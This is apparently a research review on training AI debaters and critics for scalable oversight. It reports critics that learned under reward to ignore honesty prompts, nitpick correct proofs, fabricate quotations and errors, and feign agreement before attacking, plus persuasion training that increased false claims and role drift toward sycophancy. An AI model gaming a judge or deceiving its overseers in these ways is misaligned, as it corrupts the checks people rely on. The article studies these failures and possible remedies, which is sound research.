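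The table only partly supports El and Zou's view that models misrepresent more as they become more competitive. Qwen hardly improved at selling, yet it misrepresented products more often. Llama became better at social media while spreading less disinformation. Fine-tuning of any kind may make a model somewhat less careful with its sources. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase in misrepresentation came from rewarding persuasion.

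The gains in win rate were modest for a method that changes weights, probably because the training was so light. The model went through the data once, learning from the better of two attempts each time. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-2 had a similar win rate, 58%, in the debates of Khan and colleagues, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. So gains from training against a model audience can transfer to people, at least for short sales pitches.

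### Model judges and human judges

Gains in persuasiveness with model judges may not transfer to human judges. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by two of their weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Model judges had rated the Claude debater 139 Elo points higher, which implies winning about 69% of debates between the two. With human judges, the two debaters produced very similar results. The model judges also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, so the researchers had to impose strict word limits. Without such limits, optimising for a model judge's verdict could mostly teach a debater to write at length.

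None of these studies tried every method on the same model and task. The best evidence on persuading people is that a good prompt and best-of-N sampling each add about two points, while fine-tuning on successful conversations adds almost nothing. Arnesen and colleagues got their large gain from repeated preference training to persuade a model judge, and nobody has shown that people would find those debaters equally convincing.

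El and Zou report that false claims increased when training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, even though the prompt still explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

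## When a critic's instructions conflict with its reward, which prevails?

In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind set up a more direct conflict between instruction and reward than El and Zou had. They told a critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for votes against them. The critic conceded at first but rarely did so by the end of training, and a second critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way.

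### One model in two roles

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, already trained on example answers, played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was assessing a model that was better at mathematics than it was.

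Each debate went as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample this decision eight times.
4. The proposer's reward, $r$, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is $1-r$.

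If the proposer gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Neither reward depends on the true answer, which the researchers used only for measurement.

For each problem, the training procedure picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it, and played each version out to a verdict. When it picked the critic's turn, the result was several critiques of the same solution, each with its own reward. If one critique conceded and another objected, the rewards showed which had done better against that solution. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the one they used without a critic.

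### Two prompts with the same result

The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it that its "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". The critic had to explain the one error that changed the answer if the solution was wrong, or say it had found no material flaws if the solution was right. The prompt described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role.

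An alternative prompt, which the researchers call "incentive-aligned", asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. It told a critic that couldn't find an error to point the judge to the part that most needed checking instead of saying the solution was correct, because the critic might have missed something. The prompt didn't ask the critic to invent faults, and like the default prompt, it told the critic to ignore minor issues.

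Kenton and colleagues report that training produced "the exact same learned adversarial and nitpicking behavior" under both prompts. The critics therefore disobeyed both prompts. They raised trivial objections that they had been told to avoid, and those given the default prompt also stopped confirming correct solutions.

The evidence for this comparison is weaker than that wording suggests. Only one of the four main debate runs used the alternative prompt, and the other three used different word limits. The description of the critics' behaviour comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and the study includes no count of concessions at any stage. A count could show, for example, that the critic with the default prompt still conceded twice as often at the end. But a change from frequent to rare concessions is large enough to notice without careful counting, and the reward gives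 good reason to expect it.

Other instructions in the same prompts remained effective. The critic had to stay within a word limit and put its private reasoning in a marked section, and the researchers penalized violations of both rules. The penalty for exceeding the limit grew with the number of excess words, while breaking the rule about private reasoning replaced the whole reward with −1. Nothing in the reward enforced the instruction to be honest. The reward therefore weakened the effect of that instruction, which lost the critic votes, without teaching the model to ignore its prompt in general.

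### What a concession costs

Suppose the proposer has solved a problem correctly and the critic knows it. If the critic confirms the solution, all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic receives nothing. It could instead complain that the solution doesn't specify whether a variable must be a whole number. This detail doesn't affect the answer, but if the complaint wins one of the eight votes on average, the critic earns 0.125 more by complaining than by confirming the solution.

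A critic is often unsure whether a solution is right. Let $p$ be the probability that it is wrong. Let $o$ be the expected share of votes against the solution if the critic makes its best objection, and $c$ the share if it concedes, with subscripts for wrong ($w$) and right ($r$) solutions. The expected gain from objecting is

$$p\,(o_w-c_w)+(1-p)\,(o_r-c_r)$$

If neither bracket is negative, the gain can't be negative for any value of $p$. Conceding therefore never increases the critic's reward if, whether the solution is right or wrong, the critic has some objection that wins at least as many votes as a concession would. This holds even when the critic is certain that the solution is right.

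The condition is easy to meet, because the objection only has to do better than an admission that the proposer is right. The judge's instructions probably made it even easier. Kenton and colleagues told the judge that the critic had orders to find flaws even in correct solutions, but the default prompt gave the critic no such orders. A judge that relies on this description should treat a concession as especially strong evidence for the solution, so a critic that followed the honest prompt would win almost no votes.

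If the judge were never persuaded by an unfounded objection, $o_r$ and $c_r$ would both be zero. The critic would then get the same reward for a correct solution whatever it wrote, and the prompt might decide how it behaved. The pressure to attack correct work therefore comes as much from the judge's mistakes as from the rule that rewards the critic for votes. Training could also reduce this pressure by giving the critic an incentive to concede, for instance by rewarding accurate criticism. In preliminary experiments, the researchers allowed debates to end in a draw, which might have created such an incentive. They report that these runs did no better than training without a critic, but they don't report whether the critic conceded more.

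Averaging the votes also rewards objections that seldom persuade the judge. If the reward depended on a majority, and each of the eight votes independently had a one-in-eight chance of going to the critic, the critic would win five or more only about 0.1% of the time. The gain from the complaint in the example would fall from 0.125 to about 0.001. The critics in the study did learn such objections, which occasionally earned a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority. The researchers averaged the votes to make the reward less noisy, but this probably helped teach the critics to nitpick. A majority rule wouldn't remove the incentive, though, since some unfounded objections fool the judge nearly every time.

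### What the trained critic wrote

Kenton and colleagues describe two main strategies that the trained critics used. One was to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. The other was to quibble over ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex.

The first strategy sounds like honest criticism, and it often was. But the judge had to rule only on the final answer, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right one. An objection to the skipped step is then accurate, but the judge should still not vote for the critic. The fault is real, so the critique isn't quite spurious, though the honest prompt had asked for faults that change the answer. The judge can't easily tell whether a gap matters. The researchers point out that once the judge stops trusting the proposer's reasoning, it may have to work out the answer itself.

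Two published transcripts from the later part of training show how similar a sound objection and an unfounded one can look. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a certain sum could go as low as about 3.62. The judge agreed with the critic, who correctly replied that this value is impossible because the equation involved would then have only one real solution, and the problem needs three.

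In the other, the proposer had to find every $x$ for which $\log_2 x$, $1+\log_4 x$ and $\log_8 4x$ form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. It answered 64 and 1/4, which the study counts as correct. It also ruled out $x=1$, where the terms would be 0, 1 and 2/3. The critic said the proposer was wrong and called this extra check a contradiction. In the one published vote, the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

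Both critiques open by stating flatly that the proposer is wrong, then announce a "single, outcome-changing error". That phrase comes from the prompts, which use it when the critic has found a real mistake, but the trained critic also used it on a correct solution. A judge therefore can't tell from the critic's confidence whether it has found a real mistake.

The critic seems to have learned most of this early. In a run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues matched critics and proposers from different points in training against each other. Later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first quarter of training, after which the improvement was hard to see. Proposers kept improving until about 40% of the way through. These results are win rates, so they don't show exactly when the concessions stopped.

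### Players told to mislead

The researchers also tested the opposite conflict by giving the proposer a dishonest instruction. They told it to solve each problem correctly in private, plan a subtle mistake, and present a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The judge received its usual instructions.

At first the proposer obeyed, but clumsily. Its reasoning contained sudden leaps, and it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In a transcript from 5% of the way through training, it found no number that met the problem's conditions but answered 1024 anyway. Later it solved the problems, and its behaviour became indistinguishable from that of a proposer with the ordinary prompt. In the run with a weakened judge and no critic, the proposer took about a fifth of the training to learn to disregard the instruction.

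The misleading prompt told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by inventing a flaw in a correct solution or defending an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues tried this only with a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its visible response. The proposer in that run had also been told to mislead. Early in training, the critic was vague and pedantic, and often overlooked or accepted obvious errors. Later it made up arithmetic mistakes and bluffed frequently. Training didn't correct this behavior, and the critic fooled the judge.

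The reward seems to have fixed one role and not the other. The reason becomes clearer when each instruction is set beside what the reward paid for:

| Role | Instruction | What earned reward | Did they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Give a wrong answer and hide the mistake | An answer that the judge accepts | Yes, as long as right answers win more votes |
| Critic, if the solution is right | Invent a flaw | Votes against the solution | No |
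| Critic, if the solution is wrong | Defend the solution | Votes against the solution | Yes |

A proposer that followed its instruction had to get a false answer past the judge, and in most of these runs past a critic too. A correct solution was easier to defend. The prompt also made disobedience easy. It told the proposer to find the correct answer before planning the mistake, so the model could get a higher reward just by leaving the mistake out.

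The critic's instruction conflicted with its reward only when the solution was wrong, and such cases became rarer as the proposer learned to ignore its own prompt. If the proposer was right in three out of four debates, the critic's instruction and reward agreed in those three, and the reward encouraged it to lie. Training could still have taught the critic to attack wrong solutions instead of defending them, which would show that the reward overrode its instruction, but the study doesn't separately describe how the critic treated wrong solutions late in training.

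It's also doubtful how much the misleading prompt contributed to the critic's lies. With the weakened judge, a critic without that prompt also relied mainly on bluffs, routinely making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The prompt may have added something, since the judge performed worse when the critic had it, but the reward and the weakened judge were enough to produce fabrication without it.

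The reward did not make the proposer honest either. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer first learned to ignore the instruction to mislead, then learned to exploit the judge. It gave correct answers only while they were the easiest way to win votes. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, because misleading behaviour is easier to unlearn when it comes from a prompt than when earlier training has put it into the weights.

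### Agreeing first and attacking later

A smaller experiment on open models, run at about the same time, produced even more blatant partisanship. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was either Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model, depending on the run. The proposer solved problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the critic examined the solution. In a short version of the game, the judge decided after one critique. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then spoke last.

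Training ran for about 100 steps, each with 64 questions and eight debates per question. The debaters' system prompts included a note about seeking the truth, so here too the reward conflicted with an instruction, at least on correct solutions. The researchers didn't test the note's effect.

The critic learned to condemn every solution, repeating in emotive language that it was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. Both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions, and the weaker judge did so sooner and to a greater extent.

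In the longer game, the critic also conceded strategically. It first said that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The researchers call this a back-stab. It presumably worked because the proposer had used its only reply before the critic raised an objection. The opening formula of Radhakrishnan's debater was a milder form of this tactic. A researcher who counted concessions only in the critic's opening turn would have mistakenly judged this critic to be unusually fair.

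The payoff argument also explains the back-stab. Conceding lowers the critic's reward only if it affects the verdict, so an early concession does the critic little harm if it can withdraw it before the judge decides. The team blamed the critic's one-sided reward and its right to speak last. One remedy they suggested is to have both sides write their closing statements at the same time, which would stop the critic from saving its attack until nobody can respond.

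These results come from a single random seed, although the researchers say that their other experiments looked similar. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training, and that they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. When a proposer is nearly always right, a critic rewarded for objecting has few real errors to find. This may explain some of the difference in severity between the two studies. Length may also contribute, since 768 tokens is several times what the DeepMind critics could use in a critique.

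### Limiting the critic's words

Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their preliminary runs. The critic's responses grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate, whatever the quality of the solution, by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, as the team explains in a post on the study. They now consider judge exploitation the default result of this kind of training unless the rules restrict the players.

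Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critique restored the balance. The limits applied only to what the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game. Even within the limits, critics wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge had to reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw.

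A word limit removes one way of exploiting the judge, but a critic can still invent a quotation in very few words. The limit also restricts honest criticism, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers acknowledge this drawback but have no evidence yet of how many real faults the limit kept the critic from explaining.

In runs with the weakened judge and a rebuttal, the proposer could behave just as badly, using bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. In one published example, the critic only asked the judge to check a piece of calculus with particular care, which is close to what the alternative prompt recommends. The proposer replied that the critic had misrepresented its argument and that the criticism was baseless. The calculus was correct, but the proposer's prompt had told it to argue as hard as it could against any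 critique, so here the instruction and the reward encouraged the same behavior.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the critic is for. After training, developers who use this method would discard the critic and keep only the proposer's first response. In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that such a critic may lie, as long as the proposer learns to write correct solutions that survive the attack. On this view, prompting the critic to be honest was never essential. The transcripts still disappointed them, because much of what the critic wrote was meant to impress the judge and would not have tested the solution.

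Whatever the word limit, the critic has the advantage of reading the solution before it writes. It can fit its objection to that text, while the proposer has to prepare for every objection in advance. This makes the critic more likely to find an objection that wins a vote.

Both studies used mathematics, where a judge can at least try to check an objection line by line. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more difficulty telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective tasks. Critics would then have a stronger incentive to object. A critic can always find a paragraph in a good essay that some readers would have written differently, whereas it may have to bluff to win one vote in eight against a correct proof.

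## Can a critic be trained to object only when there is a fault?

The critics in the DeepMind study stopped confirming correct solutions because a confirmation earned them nothing, so an obvious remedy is to reward something else. Let $r$ be the share of the judge's votes that accept the solution. Let $y$ be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat y$ be the critic's own verdict on the same scale. A developer could then choose between these rewards:

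$$R_{\text{defeat}}=1-r$$

$$R_{\text{classify}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\hat y=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{guide}}=y\,r+(1-y)(1-r)$$

The defeat reward, which produced the behaviour described above, can be computed without ground-truth labels, which record whether each solution is right. The classification reward is given when the critic judges the solution correctly, and the guidance reward when the critic brings the judge to the correct verdict. Both depend on $y$, so they require labels.

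With some invented vote counts, the rewards compare as follows:

| Solution and critique | Votes for the solution | Defeat | Classification | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the critic confirms it | 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, but the critic objects | 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Wrong, but the critic confirms it | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the critic explains the error | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

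Only the defeat reward favours unfounded objections, but neither of the other two directly rewards honest reasoning. The classification reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. The guidance reward is just as high for an invented error as for the real one if the solution is wrong and the judge rejects it.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues tried both label-based rewards. They kept the proposer fixed, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on unseen problems with the classification reward, but improved only slowly with the guidance reward.

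The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial assessment. The table shows why the second problem would slow learning. Confirming a correct solution instead of objecting to it raises the classification reward by 1 but the guidance reward by only 0.125. If the judge votes the same way whatever the critic writes, every critique of a given solution earns the same guidance reward, so that reward gives the critic nothing to learn from.

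The classification result suggests that lack of ability wasn't the main obstacle to honest criticism. It doesn't show that the critics in the main runs knew when they were attacking correct work, because the critic that produced it had extra training with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the arguments of the critics in the main runs in detail, so nobody knows whether the guidance reward made those critics more honest or only better at moving the judge toward the right answer.

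The need for labels is a serious limitation, because a developer who had them for every problem could train the proposer on them directly. A critic trained on problems with known answers would be useful mainly if its skill carried over to problems whose answers are unknown.

### Training on planted bugs

OpenAI had already tried something like this with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

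The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique had found it. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the rankings. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT, which had only been prompted to criticise. It also reported fewer nonexistent bugs and made fewer trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times the pre-training compute to match its bug detection. Training a critic therefore doesn't have to make it more prone to unfounded or trivial objections. The contractors were told to favour accurate critiques and mark down nitpicking, whereas the DeepMind critics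 earned votes by nitpicking.

CriticGPT did not escape the trade-off between finding bugs and inventing them. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. After reinforcement learning alone, the critic was cautious: more of its claims were true, but on naturally occurring bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT. The researchers therefore added a search that made the critic quote and comment on more passages, then chose among 28 candidate critiques by the score

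$$\text{reward-model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}$$

Raising $\lambda$ produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. This let the team adjust the balance without retraining, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training other models. They describe the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks as "still quite high". Human reviewers had a much lower rate, and people working with CriticGPT had a rate between the two.

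The critic's skill carried over to other tasks to some extent. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, this reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic evidently found faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those reports may have been accurate but minor.

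### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Later researchers have mostly trained critics on mathematics, where labels are easier to get. A reward based only on whether the critic's verdict is right is noisy. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic that guesses at random can be right half the time, so training often rewards a correct verdict supported by bad reasoning. A proposer is much less likely to reach the right final answer by accident.

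In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they trained a model to check proofs. Experts had given each proof a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker earned a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for predicting $s'$. If the experts had scored a proof 0, the checker could report a gap that didn't exist, predict 0 and still receive the full reward.

They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score earned little if the faults were invented. The meta-verifier's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker's scores remained equally accurate. Because these ratings were also part of the training reward, the checker may partly have learned to write whatever the meta-verifier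 rated highly.

#### Rewarding what happens after the critique

A developer can also reward a critic according to what happens when the proposer revises its solution. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this could make critics too timid or too aggressive. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic tended to leave wrong answers alone. Another reward gave 1 for a wrong answer that became right, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 otherwise. The critic trained with it helped correct more wrong answers but also risked spoiling right ones.

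The numbers help explain why the critic is aggressive. Let $p$ be the probability that the solution is wrong. If an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, objecting increases the expected reward when $p>0.2(1-p)$, that is, when $p>1/6$. To maximize expected reward, the critic should therefore object even to some solutions it thinks are probably right.

*ReCrit* (2026) uses weights that discourage this. The reward is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, -1 when a right answer becomes wrong, 0.6 when a right answer stays right, and -0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong. Repairing a wrong answer therefore scores 1.1 more than leaving it wrong, while spoiling a right answer scores 1.6 less than keeping it. Under the same assumption about repairs, objecting raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above about 59%. How readily the critic objects thus depends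 heavily on a few numbers that the developer chooses.

Xi and colleagues preferred to train the critic in two stages. They first rewarded it for classifying answers correctly, then added a reward for useful feedback while keeping a smaller reward for classification. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for accurate judgments and useful feedback.

### How often do critics object to correct work?

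These studies seldom report how often a trained critic objects to correct work. On the MATH benchmark, the larger critic that Xi and colleagues trained classified 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 67.6% for a critic that had only imitated examples. The other 14.8% were either errors it missed or correct answers it objected to. About 45.7% of the original answers were correct, so the trained critic could have objected to anywhere from none to 32% of those correct answers.

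An accurate critic can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, about 73% of the objections are justified. If the proposer improves to 98%, only about 14% are justified, even though the critic hasn't become worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company, where real failures were so rare that even a 1% false-positive rate could overwhelm the people reviewing the alerts. The company softened its evaluators' prompts and used a collection of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases.

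Models can also object too much when they are not rewarded for defeating anyone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave model overseers records of how a piece of work had been done. More detailed records led them to reject 21 percentage points more of the correct work, while their ability to detect planted errors stayed the same. The effect varied between models. A rise in objections during training therefore does not by itself show that a critic has become partisan, because what it reads may also have changed.

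#### Deciding when an objection is worth making

OpenAI's later code reviewer was trained to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted it to report findings with a high value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

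Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. Even a reviewer that follows this rule perfectly may therefore be wrong quite often when missed bugs waste a lot of time.

In practice, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because people may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that oversensitivity is acceptable in a checker used only to train other models, though a code-writing model might become overly cautious to satisfy it. Such a checker can perhaps be less accurate than one whose comments people have to read.

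### Making unfounded objections expensive

Where there are no labels, developers could instead change the rules of the debate. The researchers whose Qwen critic learned to agree first and attack later suggested simultaneous final statements and a large penalty whenever the proposer could show that a critique was spurious. They reported no results for either change, and were unsure whether such fixes would make the debate reliable or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

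Consider the objection that gains the critic 0.125 in votes on a correct solution. If the proposer exposes it half the time and the critic keeps its votes either way, a penalty $F$ makes the expected gain

$$0.125-0.5F$$

The critic does better by conceding only if the penalty exceeds 0.25. If the proposer exposes only one unfounded objection in 20, the penalty must exceed 2.5, which is more than twice the highest reward the critic could get from the judge's votes.

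This calculation assumes the critic knows the solution is right. Suppose instead that it is unsure, that a sound objection gains 0.75, and that one sound objection in ten is wrongly penalised. With a penalty of 0.5 and the original detection rate of one half, objecting is still worthwhile whenever the critic puts the chance of an error above about 15%. With a penalty of 2, that threshold rises to about 61%. A larger penalty would therefore discourage many unfounded objections that a small one would still reward, but it could also stop a critic from raising a reasonable suspicion.

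Somebody also has to decide which objections are spurious. The proposer would have an incentive to accuse every critic, even when the critique was sound. If the judge decides, the penalty depends on the same judge whose mistakes rewarded unfounded objections. A separate checker like the meta-verifier might do better, because Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one. But they trained theirs on experts' ratings, so this solution would again require some labels.

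Simultaneous final statements would address the critic's advantage in speaking last. They would probably also need a rule that the judge ignore new objections in those statements, because otherwise the critic could save an objection for the end, when the proposer couldn't respond to it. Neither rule would remove the reward for an unfounded objection made earlier.

Draws would change the incentive more directly. If a critic could settle for a draw worth half the votes, it would earn 0.5 on a correct solution instead of the 0.125 it could expect from objecting. But if a sound objection would win 0.75, the critic would do better to settle unless it thought the solution was more than 60% likely to be wrong. The draw would therefore also discourage some justified objections.

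When Kenton and colleagues permitted draws, training did no better than it did without a critic. This result is discouraging, but it comes from preliminary runs.

### Should a critic be free to agree?

Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer, and their untrained critics helped some weak judges. Supporters of this approach say that forcing a critic to object misrepresents what the model believes. The fact that a critic objects is evidence of a fault, and then only some evidence, if the critic could have agreed. Letting the critic choose also seems closer to the 2018 debate proposal, in which nobody has to defend a lie.

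Opponents of this approach reply that a model that may agree is only an aid to the grader. Scalable oversight has to work when a capable model is trying to get a false verdict accepted, and an experiment in which no model is trying to win does not test this. The approach also faces a practical objection. The team that trained the Qwen critic found that when two debaters could each propose any answer, they often gave essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Assigning one model to criticise the other produced more useful disagreements.

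Supporters accept that their experiments were not adversarial, and have suggested a reward that would keep some competition. When the proposer and critic disagree, one would gain and the other lose. When they agree, both would get nothing if they were right and a penalty if they were wrong. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, agreeing on a right answer is worth the same as a draw in which each side gets half the votes. The penalty would discourage the critic from agreeing too easily, but applying it requires labels showing which answers are correct.

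The objection about adversarial pressure seems right for experiments with prompted critics, since letting a model agree shows little about what it would do if objecting were rewarded. But forcing a prompted critic to object doesn't test that either. The default prompt allowed the DeepMind critic to agree, but it learned from its reward not to. The reward for a trained critic therefore has to leave it free to agree, whatever the prompt permits.

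## Does an adversarial role last outside the setting that produced it?

A critic's habit of objecting does more harm if it carries over to other work. A debater has the opposite problem if it drops its role before the debate ends. Four kinds of change can test whether a role lasts: a longer conversation, arguments against the model's side, new instructions, and tasks unlike those the model was trained on. A model can keep its role under one of these changes but not another. For example, a debater might keep its side through twenty friendly messages and drop it at the first good objection.

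Much of the evidence comes from experiments on personas, which are characters or manners of speaking that developers prompt or train a model to adopt. This evidence bears on partisanship only indirectly, because a model can stay sarcastic while agreeing with everything its opponent says.

### Roles that fade in long conversations

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested roles as simple as "Always reply in French". Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the latest message with a test question, and used software to check whether the reply followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own prompts and began to follow their partner's, which they had never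 seen. For example, a model told to reply in French might become cheerful if its partner had been told to be joyful.

The researchers suspected the attention mechanism, which gives every earlier piece of text a weight when the model writes the next piece. The weights add up to 1. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on piece $i$ at step $t$, and the system prompt takes up the first $m$ pieces, the prompt's share of attention is

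$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_{t,i}$$

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. But in a smaller LLaMA model, the prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Text from the other speaker therefore seems to weaken the prompt more than length alone does, which would be a problem for a debater who has to read an opponent's speeches.

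Li and colleagues tested a remedy that replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, a 4% share of attention becomes 20%. The model followed its prompt more consistently but scored somewhat lower on MMLU. Repeating the prompt during the conversation also helped, especially in later rounds. Neither result proves that fading attention caused the drift, because extra attention to an instruction could strengthen its effect whatever had weakened it.

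Newer models also drift from their assigned roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents with assigned roles, mostly in commercial transactions. Agents abandoned their roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and task. The failure appeared as conversations passed about seven turns per agent. Reasoning models failed this way in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce the rate. Requiring replies to follow a set structure reduced it to 9%.

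Other studies measured drift from a model's default assistant persona rather than from a role assigned in a prompt. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations, and neither model family nor the use of reasoning predicted its size. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found only slight drift in conversations about coding and writing, but much more in those about therapy or philosophy. A role that lasts through a mathematics debate may therefore not last through one about ethics.

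Drift has at least two possible explanations besides fading attention, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews both. A model may return to the response patterns its training made most likely, or it may become sycophantic because training rewarded agreeable replies. The three explanations predict different things about partisans. Fading attention should weaken any assigned side. A return to default patterns should weaken an assigned side only if the model wouldn't have taken it anyway, and sycophancy should pull the model towards the views of whoever it is talking to.

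How researchers measure drift also matters. *SPASM* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question about its persona before the conversation, $A^{(0)}$, with its answer at turn $t$:

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)}=1-\cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

Here $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. This measure is better suited to tracking a persona than a partisan role. A debater that found a new argument for the same side could score as having drifted, while one that repeated its case and added "but my opponent is right" might show almost no drift.

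Length alone is probably a minor problem in the trained debates described so far, because each side usually spoke only once or twice. It would be a much bigger problem for a prompted critic that had to review another model's work throughout a long coding session.

### Partisans who drift towards the model's own views

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, studied roles closer to ordinary partisanship. They had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposed views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. In each debate, a Republican and a Democrat talked with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". The researchers took that agent's opinions as a sign of the model's own leaning. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the seriousness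 of the problem from 0 to 10. The conversation the agents saw did not include these ratings.

With GPT-3.5, the third agent's ratings stayed steady and the partisans' ratings moved towards them, especially in the first round. On every topic except illegal immigration, the third agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans' ratings shifted a lot towards its position.

Counter-argument can't fully explain this shift. The partisans moved the same way without the third agent, and two Republicans who talked only to each other also became more moderate. By contrast, Taubenfeld and colleagues point out, groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme. A return to the model's default views explains the result better, because it doesn't require anyone to argue for those views. It also fits Qian's finding that newer models nearly always kept the same answer through a discussion.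 Qian never assigned those models an opinion, so they presumably held their default views from the start.

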